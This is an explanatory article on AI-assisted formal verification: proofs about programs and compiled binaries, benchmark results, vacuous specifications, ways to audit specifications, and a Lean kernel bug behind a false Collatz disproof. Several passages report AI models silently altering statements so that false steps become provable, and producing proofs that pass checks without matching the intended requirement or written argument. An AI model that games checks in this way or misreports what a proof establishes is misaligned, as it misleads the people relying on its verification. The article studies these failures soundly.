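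The length check in the earlier example failed because it added 4 to `len` before comparing, and the sum could wrap round. The repaired program accepts a message only if `len` itself is at most 60. Number the buffer's 64 bytes from 0 to 63, with the header in positions 0 to 3 and the data from position 4 onwards. The contract is short:

- Precondition: `len` is a whole number from 0 to 2^32 − 1. Every 32-bit length satisfies this, so it excludes nothing.
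- Postcondition: the program writes only to positions 0 to 63.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let L be any length that the precondition allows.
2. Suppose L is greater than 60. The program rejects the message and copies no data, so it writes nothing outside the buffer.
3. Suppose L is at most 60. The program copies L bytes to positions 4 to L + 3. Since L + 3 is at most 63, they all lie inside the buffer. The sum can't wrap round, because 63 is far below 2^32.
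4. Every L is either greater than 60 or at most 60, so the postcondition always holds.

Step 2 deals with 4,294,967,235 lengths at once and step 3 with the other 61. For 64-bit lengths the argument would be the same.

The old check can't be proved correct this way. Step 3 would have to start from (L + 4) mod 2^32 ≤ 64, which doesn't imply that L is at most 60. The proof fails at the line where the program is wrong, which is why people who try to prove software correct tend to find bugs in it.

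### A loop and its invariant

Step 3 took for granted that copying L bytes writes to positions 4 to L + 3 and nowhere else. If the program copies one byte at a time, that needs a proof too:

```
i = 0
while i < len:
    buffer[4 + i] = data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A suitable loop invariant is:

0 ≤ i ≤ len ≤ 60, and the first i bytes of the data are in the buffer, starting at position 4

It holds for these reasons:

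- Before the first round, i is 0 and the program hasn't copied anything yet, so there is nothing to check except that `len` is at most 60, which the length check ensures.
- A round happens only while i is less than `len`, so i is at most 59 and the program writes to position 63 at the latest. Adding one to i then makes it at most `len`, and one more byte is in place.
- The loop stops when i is no longer less than `len`. The invariant says i is at most `len`, so the two are equal and the whole message is in place.

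Symbolic execution would need 61 paths to cover the valid lengths. These three steps cover every valid length, and a buffer of a billion bytes would need no more than the same three steps.

The invariant doesn't show that the loop stops. Proving that requires a quantity that shrinks in every round and can't fall below zero, which here is `len` − i. In Dafny, this quantity goes in a decreases clause.

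The loop also reads from `data`, and the contract above covers only writes. The sender chooses `len`, so a message could pass the repaired length check with `len` set to 60 but contain only 10 bytes of data. The loop would then read 50 bytes that belong to something else. Dafny rejects the loop until somebody adds a precondition that `data` contains at least `len` bytes, which every caller must then prove. Someone who proved only the first contract could truthfully call the program verified and still ship this bug.

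### Who writes the proof and who checks it

These proofs are longer than the code they describe, and real programs have far more loops. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Dafny's SMT solver automates much of this work, but most developers have never learned the logic they need to write the remaining invariants and hints.

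LLMs can write the hints, and increasingly the entire proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof writing one of the best uses for LLMs, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. He calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. Checkers' kernels occasionally have bugs, but the bigger limit is that they don't check whether the statement was worth proving.

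In 2025, models still needed a lot of help with this work. On Dafny's blog, academic researchers described dafny-annotator, which combined an LLM with a search for annotations that the verifier accepts. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user of proof tools was surprised to find that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though it still needed him to manage the project.

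*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compares coding and proving in general-purpose models, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted the same 20 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of programming problems with formal specifications in Lean. They had to write code that passed the tests and, separately, prove that the benchmark's reference code met its specification. The paper reports success rates 75 to 95 percentage points lower for proving than for coding, so no model can have completed more than a quarter of the proofs.

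Systems built for proving do much better. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that its prover, Aristotle, settled 183 of Verina's 189 specifications (96.8%). It proved 160 and showed that the other 23 were false, which means that the code in the benchmark didn't meet its own specification. At most 166 of the 189 can therefore be proved, so a score that counts only proofs can't reach 88%. Such a score isn't directly comparable with one that also counts specifications shown to be false.

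Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports scores on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software, of 94% for the company's own prover, Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro. Both benchmarks supply the specification. In the 884 tasks of *VeriBench* (2026), an agent starts from ordinary Python and has to write the specification itself, along with the Lean version and the proof. A failure at any stage sharply lowers the overall score, which seems right because a proof of the wrong specification is of little use.

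General-purpose models have also caught up on very large proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, the four-colour theorem, the first major theorem to be formalised after a computer-assisted proof, took about 60,000 lines of Rocq in 2005, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

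### Proofs about a copy of the program

A theorem about software applies to a mathematical object, and someone has to connect that object to the program people run. One way to do this is to rewrite the program in the proof assistant's language.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents copied its C functions into Lean line by line. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains, given its start, end and step. C's unsigned integers wrap round at 2^64, so the Lean copy uses versions of addition and subtraction that do the same. With Lean's ordinary integers, proofs about the copy would miss failures caused by wrapping, as the solver query that left out "mod 2^32" did. According to a comment in the copy, every proof has the precondition that the step is not zero.

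Before proving anything about a copy, the agents ran both it and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent then had to approve the work. By November, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work also led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

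Anyone can reproduce those bugs in the real Python, so they count even if the copies are imperfect. The theorems are less secure, because a copy may differ from the C code on an input that the tests didn't include. A theorem would then still be true of the copy but could be false of Python. Testing tens of thousands of inputs makes this unlikely for simple functions, but the main reason to want a proof is to cover the rare inputs that tests can miss.

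A second proof can close this gap. The blockchain developer Category Labs first used Rocq to study a rule about account balances when the rule existed only as a design document. According to the company's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the first bug turned up within a few weeks, before anyone had written the code. The developers later proved that the C++ function that applies the rule is equivalent to their model, so what they had proved about the model also holds for the function.

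Much AI-assisted work stops before that second proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's developer toolkits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find more. But they say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because the model chose what to formalise and how.

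### From source code to machine code

A programmer can avoid the copy by writing the program in the proof assistant's own language. That still leaves everything between the source code and the processor unverified. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed a verified Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs rely on. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so the overflow doesn't contradict it.

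The alternative is to prove a theorem about the compiled program, the list of instructions that the processor carries out, rather than the source code. Keles sees two advantages. The proof no longer depends on a model of the source language or on the compiler, which matters because compilers have many bugs. Also, because all languages end up as the same kind of instructions, one model of the processor can work for every language.

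In the length check, for example, someone writing a proof about the source code has to remember that C's 32-bit addition wraps around. Proofs about machine code include the wrap-around automatically, because it is part of the definition of the add instruction.

But the proof depends on a model of the processor, and usually also on a model of how the operating system treats a running program. Keles thinks this is still a huge amount to trust. If several proofs share a model, a mistake in it could undermine all of them, but people can also test that one model thoroughly.

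| The proof is about | What must be right besides the specification, the proof checker and the hardware |
|---|---|
| A copy of the program, as in Andrews and Zhang's work | The match between the copy and the program, plus everything in the next row |
| The source code, as with the Lean version of zlib | The model of the source language, the compiler and the runtime |
| The compiled program | The models of the processor and the operating system |

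Machine code is harder to reason about than source code, because one line of source may become several instructions and the variable names are gone. A tool has to turn the instructions and the contract into formulas to prove, as the recipient did in Necula's proof-carrying code. According to slides from Lean (2026) in June, this step had not scaled well in the proof assistants Rocq and Lean. The slides also introduced Kraken, a Lean model of the x64 processors found in most PCs. It covers programs that do one thing at a time with common registers and memory. By November, two AI companies had announced proofs about much larger compiled programs.

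### Fuzzing harnesses turned into theorems

Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that had already used AI for large verification jobs. One of these, *lf-lean*, was to translate 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean and prove the translations faithful. Theorem estimated that this would have taken people about two and three-quarter years of work. A program generated the specifications, so nobody had to define "correct" separately for each statement.

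The joint project needed a similar source of specifications for ordinary software, and it used fuzzing harnesses. A harness already defines which part of a library to run and how to pass it an input, and the fuzzer already counts a crash as a failure. The researchers turned this test into a theorem by extending its claim from the inputs tried to every input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result in more detail. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, and the proofs cover 239 entry points. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

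In words, each theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). It rests on these conditions:

- The program is this particular binary, which contains the harness and the library code. Other ways of calling the library are outside the theorem.
- The processor is a RISC-V chip that behaves like the model. RISC-V is an open processor design.
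- Linux responds to the program as the model of Linux does.
- The program runs as a single thread and is static, so it doesn't load other libraries while it runs.
- The program has a fixed memory budget. With less memory, a request could fail and send the program down a path that the proof never considered.
- Rocq's kernel accepts only valid proofs.

The number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never come close to the theorem's coverage. If "exits normally" is meant literally, the theorem also rules out endless loops.

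The conditions limit where the proof applies. Most laptops, servers and phones don't use RISC-V, so they run a different binary of the same library. A memory error in the source code would usually show up in both binaries, so the proof is good evidence for the other one too. But it doesn't prove that the other binary is safe, because the compiler could make a mistake only for x86 or ARM. The proof also doesn't cover functions that no harness calls.

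OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that attempts to prove these theorems exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including buffer overflows and logic errors. Claude prepared fixes, but a proof about a repaired library doesn't apply to the version people have already installed, which slightly qualifies the headline figure. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications of those it couldn't prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. It has invited others to verify them.

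OpenNET reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. By its figures, that is ten times as long as the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem. It gives a total of about 180 million lines, while Keles says Claude produced a billion lines for the project. People will not read proofs this long, and they don't have to if the kernel is sound. They do need to read the theorem and the models of RISC-V and Linux, which are the same for all 239 entry points.

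### Beyond the absence of crashes

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A theorem that rules out only the failures a fuzzer detects misses these bugs too. For example, the copying loop above could write every message backwards and still satisfy the theorem.

Proving that a program never gives a wrong answer requires a specification of the correct answers. Some programs have a suitable specification. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

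Python has no such standard. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it matched a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof covers every program that the description covers, but it can't show that the description is right. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases.

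### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Signal's encryption protocol is well studied, but an error in the code can make the app insecure even if the protocol is sound. The proofs concern security properties that the team specified. Proving that the code never crashes would be of little use here, because a program that sent every message unencrypted could run for years without crashing.

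The proofs cover less than many headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary was a harness for one-to-one sessions and messaging and didn't include all of libsignal, the library behind the app. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, warns that the result doesn't mean Signal has no bugs. A proof of this kind also normally assumes that nobody can break the ciphers, and shows that the program uses them properly. If someone did break a cipher, the messages would no longer be safe, even though the theorem would still be true.

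Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on the model Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs over four weeks. DeepMind estimates that such work used to take expert teams years. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) notes that DeepMind has released the proof files, so outsiders can run the checker themselves.

The published sizes of the proof differ. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives more than three million lines of Lean. Schock gives more than six million, and EconoTimes about 6.5 million. The larger figures are consistent with "more than three million" and may include material that the smaller one leaves out, but three million is the safer number to quote. The difference matters little because length is a poor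 measure of what a proof establishes. In the Fermat project, for example, failed early attempts made up about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, not counting boilerplate.

The share that people had to read is a more useful number. According to Schock, the system passed only about 1% of the codebase to humans for review. If that means 1% of the Lean, it is roughly 30,000 to 65,000 lines, depending on which total is right. That is far less than the whole but still a lot to read, and Keles's worry about long definitions applies to all of it.

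DeepMind also tested whether its method could recognise insecure code. The team took an isolated version of Signal's code and restored two flaws that its developers had fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was unsafe. This is reassuring, because a specification that any program could satisfy would have let both flaws through. But the team knew about these flaws beforehand, and two examples can't show how the specification would handle a kind of mistake nobody has made yet.

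## Checking that the specification says what was meant

If the specification leaves out an important requirement, a wrong program can come with a correct proof. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning that every step is valid but the conclusion establishes little or nothing about that requirement.

### A maximum function that returns 0

Suppose someone asks an LLM for a function that returns the largest number in a list. In an example from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, the postcondition requires only that the result r satisfies:

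r ≥ 0

A function that ignores the list and always returns 0 meets this postcondition, so Dafny accepts it. For the list [5, 3, 7] it returns 0 instead of 7, and the proof is still correct. The mistake is easy to overlook because the condition is named `MaxCorrect`, and a reader who sees that name may not look up its definition.

If the list can contain negative numbers, the postcondition also rules out correct answers. The largest number in [−3, −1] is −1, which is less than 0. A correct function would therefore fail verification, while the one that always returns 0 would pass.

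A better postcondition has two parts:

- r is one of the numbers in the list.
- No number in the list is greater than r.

The contract for a function that returns the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. Without the first part, the function could return a million for [5, 3, 7]. Without the second, it could return 3. The contract also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no largest number.

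A precondition can make a proof vacuous too, if no input satisfies it. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from FaithformBench, a test of how well models translate mathematics into Lean. The model had to translate a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. A claim about every x that meets an impossible condition is true whatever it concludes, so the false step became provable, as it would have with any other number in place of 51. Every specially trained translation model in the test made silent changes like this, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

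### What Dafny had proved about 1,625 programs

Developers of AI systems that write verified code often report a single number, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues split it into three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the requirement?

If a system keeps its specification in a separate file, a short script is enough to answer the second question. The script checks whether any postcondition mentions a condition or function defined in that file.

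The researchers applied the script to a 2025 method in which an LLM writes a program in Dafny and a tool converts it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification. The figures for two other benchmarks were 2.7% and 2.3%.

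Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't by itself make a proof vacuous, so the other 98.1% may include proofs that aren't. For a function that doubles a number, the postcondition r = 2x states the whole requirement without mentioning any other file, yet the script rejects it. The script also accepts a reference to a condition that is always true, even though such a condition requires nothing of the code.

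Most of the accepted HumanEval programs (94.7%) had no postcondition. Dafny had proved basic properties of these programs, such as that they finish, but not that they give the right answer. The programs included examples with expected answers, but Dafny assumes that these hold during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The method's prompt probably explains much of the lack of postconditions, because its sample program has none either.

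Most of the code was still right, but the evidence for that is HumanEval's tests, which about 93% of the attempts passed. The 99.1% acceptance rate adds very little to that evidence.

To study the third question, the researchers ran their own system, VCG, on two sets of problems in Rust. VCG rejects any component that fails the script. In one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. These failures could have come from a specification that doesn't match the requirement, an error in the conversion from Dafny to Rust, or a mistake in the tests. The study doesn't establish how many failures had each cause.

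The programs that passed the hidden tests could still have bad specifications. In the second set, 1,316 programs passed both the proof and the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. In most of the other 781, the code was probably right and the specification wrong. This matters when someone later edits the code and expects the proof to catch new mistakes.

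### Theorems that don't match their names

Mathematicians who use Lean have to check their statements for the same reason. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but won't accept any proof of it.

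People usually discover a mistake like this when they try to prove the theorem and fail. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example on purpose. It imitates Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem that, for even numbers n from 6 upwards, asks for two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. His version asks instead for:

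(p + q) − n = 0

With ordinary integers the two conditions are equivalent. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. It calculates 6 − 20 as 0, for example, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for n = 20, and likewise for every other n in question. Lean accepted the proof, but when Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary integers, 3 + 3 equaled only one of them, 6. This one example was a deliberate trick, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen by accident, but it does show that they can look ordinary.

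Sometimes the Lean statement is sound but covers less than the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, which the Xena post calls impressive in its own right.

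Whether such a gap matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-spheres, spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers claim infinitely many exist, while the Lean proof covers one. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, so that result stands even if the broader claim is wrong.

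### A checked theorem and the written argument beside it

Even if the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem exactly, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a true statement and a bad argument for it. The statement is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

In one example, a user gives ChatGPT an argument and asks for a version in Lean. The argument wrongly factorises the left side of the statement as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returns a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean proof establishes that the statement is true, but the user's argument is still wrong.

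Bastounis and colleagues say this happens because such AI systems keep revising their Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the result with the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, a faithful translation will never pass, so the system has to find a different proof.

They found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. Another bound differs in both its formula and its method of proof.

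Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, so someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up has an answer. They also don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean for it and has to check that proof.

If an AI translates the Lean proof back into English for comparison with the original text, someone has to check that translation as well. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent comparing a particular lemma with a particular Lean theorem, as they did.

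Formalising a written argument can still improve it. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost the whole paper into Lean. This exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired the gaps. Two days after it finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make. Lean did not flag these assumptions because a theorem that includes them can still be valid.

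### English answers checked against formal rules

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as its rules on refunds or leave. An LLM first translates the policy into logical rules, which the company's staff can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several LLMs translate the question and answer into logic. An SMT solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules and the facts in the question.

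AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. If someone has worked full-time for 18 months and the chatbot tells them they are eligible, the verdict is "valid". The service has seven possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and the facts in the question |
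| Invalid | The answer contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, depending on something not yet settled |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules, or the facts or rules contradict themselves |
| Translation ambiguous | The LLMs disagree about what the text means |
| No translations | Some or all of the text doesn't correspond to anything in the formal policy |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds what the service can process |

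The formal rule grants leave to people with more than 12 months of service and doesn't cover anyone else. Suppose the chatbot tells someone with six months of service that they are eligible. A personnel manager would call this wrong, but with only that rule the verdict is "satisfiable", because the answer doesn't contradict it. In English, readers usually take such a rule to exclude everyone else, but the formal version must state that exclusion explicitly.

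Once the translation is right, the solver can find errors that a reader would miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a chatbot that tells a senior visitor that $35.40 isn't enough for a park ticket. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot. The solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total down to about $35.34.

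**What "99% accuracy" measures.** AWS launched the service with a post called *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A later announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The closest published measurement is in the paper by An and colleagues, who work mostly at AWS. They tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. Their main measure is what they call soundness:

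soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A service that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards abstention, and they report that the service approved correct answers in 169 of 1,131 decisions (14.9%). Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right. Anyone who takes "detecting correct responses" literally will therefore expect far more than the benchmark supports. An AWS post on *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the 99% to "unambiguous translations", but the benchmark has no separate figure for those.

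A customer who sees an approval mainly wants to know how likely it is to be right. Of the service's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong (5.6%). When An and colleagues had LLMs judge the same answers three times and required all three judgments to agree, 30 of 396 approvals were wrong (7.6%). The solver-based service made a third as many wrong approvals, mostly because it approved fewer answers. Approving fewer can still be sensible for a bank or an insurer, which can pass the remaining questions to its staff.

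When the rules are right but a result is unexpected, the most likely cause is the LLM's translation into formal logic, according to AWS. For example, an LLM may fail to translate an employee's "two years of service" into 24 months if the policy doesn't say that service is measured in months. In An and colleagues' benchmark, requiring three LLM translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169.

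Agreement doesn't help with details that the formal policy can't express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so the customer has to read that list as well as the verdict.

Translating the policy itself can also go wrong. An and colleagues had an LLM translate an airline's refund policy that first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The LLM made the general rule absolute, so when a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the verdict was "impossible". After people spent several hours correcting the rules, wrong approvals in a test of 62 cases fell from two to none, and correct approvals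 rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. The test was small, and the people who corrected the rules could run some of the cases as they worked.

### Ways to audit a specification

**Reading the definitions.** A person who knows the requirement can read the formal statement and every definition it uses. A Lean tool called Comparator makes this easier. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator guarantees that a proof establishes the statement given in a separate file supplied in advance. The reader can then check that file and its definitions and ignore the proof.

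AI agents found the proofs in the 2026 paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* and wrote the Lean code, and the human author checked the main definitions and statements. The accompanying files list where the Lean version differs from the text, for example where it has an exact constant and the paper gives only a rate of growth.

Checking that a formal statement says what was meant becomes much harder when its definitions are long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's post says its author hasn't met anyone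 who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof counts as evidence because if one definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. But a mistake that made the definition of "simple group" too narrow could make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not expose it.

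In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) consider specification one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They argue that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can do this. This objection and Keles's similar one to verified software matter most when the definitions are long.

A specification must reject wrong answers, and people who can't judge a formula can often still recognise a wrong answer. Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, turns the postcondition into a small program that accepts or rejects a given answer. For the input [5, 3, 7], the program should accept 7 and reject 0. The postcondition r ≥ 0 accepts both, so it fails the check.

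This check exposes a weak specification only if the tester tries a wrong answer that the specification accepts. For example, a postcondition that only requires r to be one of the numbers in the list accepts 7 and rejects 0, so it passes this test even though it would also accept 3. A tester who also tries 3 and 5 as wrong answers will catch the mistake.

**Planted bugs.** A tester can also break the program on purpose and check whether it still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification is too weak. If the prover fails to find a proof, the result is less clear, because it might also fail on a correct program. A proof that the broken version is unsafe, like the two that Google DeepMind's system produced for Signal, shows that the specification rules out that bug. As with wrong answers, the tester has to think of the bug first.

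Software can look for some mistakes in a formal statement without knowing the requirement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that tests statements numerically and looks for vacuous ones, such as those with contradictory assumptions. On three sets of mathematical statements, the numerical check flagged 173, of which four were false alarms. The check for vacuous statements flagged 39, of which 21 were false alarms, but it caught a contradiction that every other method missed.

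In one of the sets, the numerical check also led reviewers to 37 statements that were wrong in the original source. One was a false bound from calculus that an LLM had translated faithfully. But a search for false statements can't find one that is true but too weak. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture would pass the check, because in Lean's arithmetic it holds for every number.

Two people or systems can formalise the same requirement separately, and a solver can then look for a case where the two versions differ. Amazon's service does this with its LLM translations of each answer. A disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong or that the English is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because LLMs trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Review by a model has similar limits. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of LLM-written specifications for Rust programs in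 which LLM judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) makes the second version more independent by deriving the possible readings of an English sentence with fixed rules instead of an LLM. If the LLM's translation is logically equivalent to one of these readings, the tool certifies it. If the tool has tried every reading its rules allow and none is equivalent, it reports that there is no match. If the comparison is inconclusive, it abstains.

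A certified translation can still have the wrong meaning, because the tool accepts a translation that matches any one of the sentence's possible readings. "Every employee reports to a manager" could mean that each employee has some manager or that all employees have the same manager. Only someone who knows the company can say which was meant.

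## Checking the proof checker and the assumptions around it

Even with the right specification, a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it and the assumptions it starts from, which together make up most of the trusted base. A proof may depend on only some of the parts in the table. A Dafny proof, for example, needs a solver but no processor model.

| Part of the trusted base | What a fault in it could do | How to test it or depend on it less |
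|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Accept a proof of a false statement | Recheck the proof with other kernels, or prove the kernel correct |
| Axioms, which are statements accepted without proof | Make false statements provable even if the kernel is perfect | List the axioms behind each theorem and question any unfamiliar ones |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn correct source code into a program that misbehaves | Fuzz the compiled program, or prove a theorem about it directly |
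| Solver | Answer "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists | Try a second solver, or have the solver produce a proof that a small checker can verify |
| Processor model | Give an instruction a different effect from the one it has on the chip | Run the same instructions on the chip and in the model, and compare |
| Operating-system model | Leave out a response that the real system can give | Compare the model with the real system's responses |

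The kernel is a compiled program, so a bug in its compiler or runtime could also affect the verdict. For years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel, until the summer of 2026, when AI systems became good at finding them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

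On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports that the proof exploited a bug that made the kernel skip a check on part of certain data-type definitions.

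On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, which Lean defines to have no proof. Because anything follows from a contradiction, someone who exploited the bug could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report and released a patched version the same day.

Someone writing an honest proof was unlikely to run into the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what users type into the kernel's language, performs the check that the kernel lacked. Kumar's proof reached the kernel by a route that bypasses the front end. Some people suggested closing that route. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could also write the stored proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs wherever they come from.

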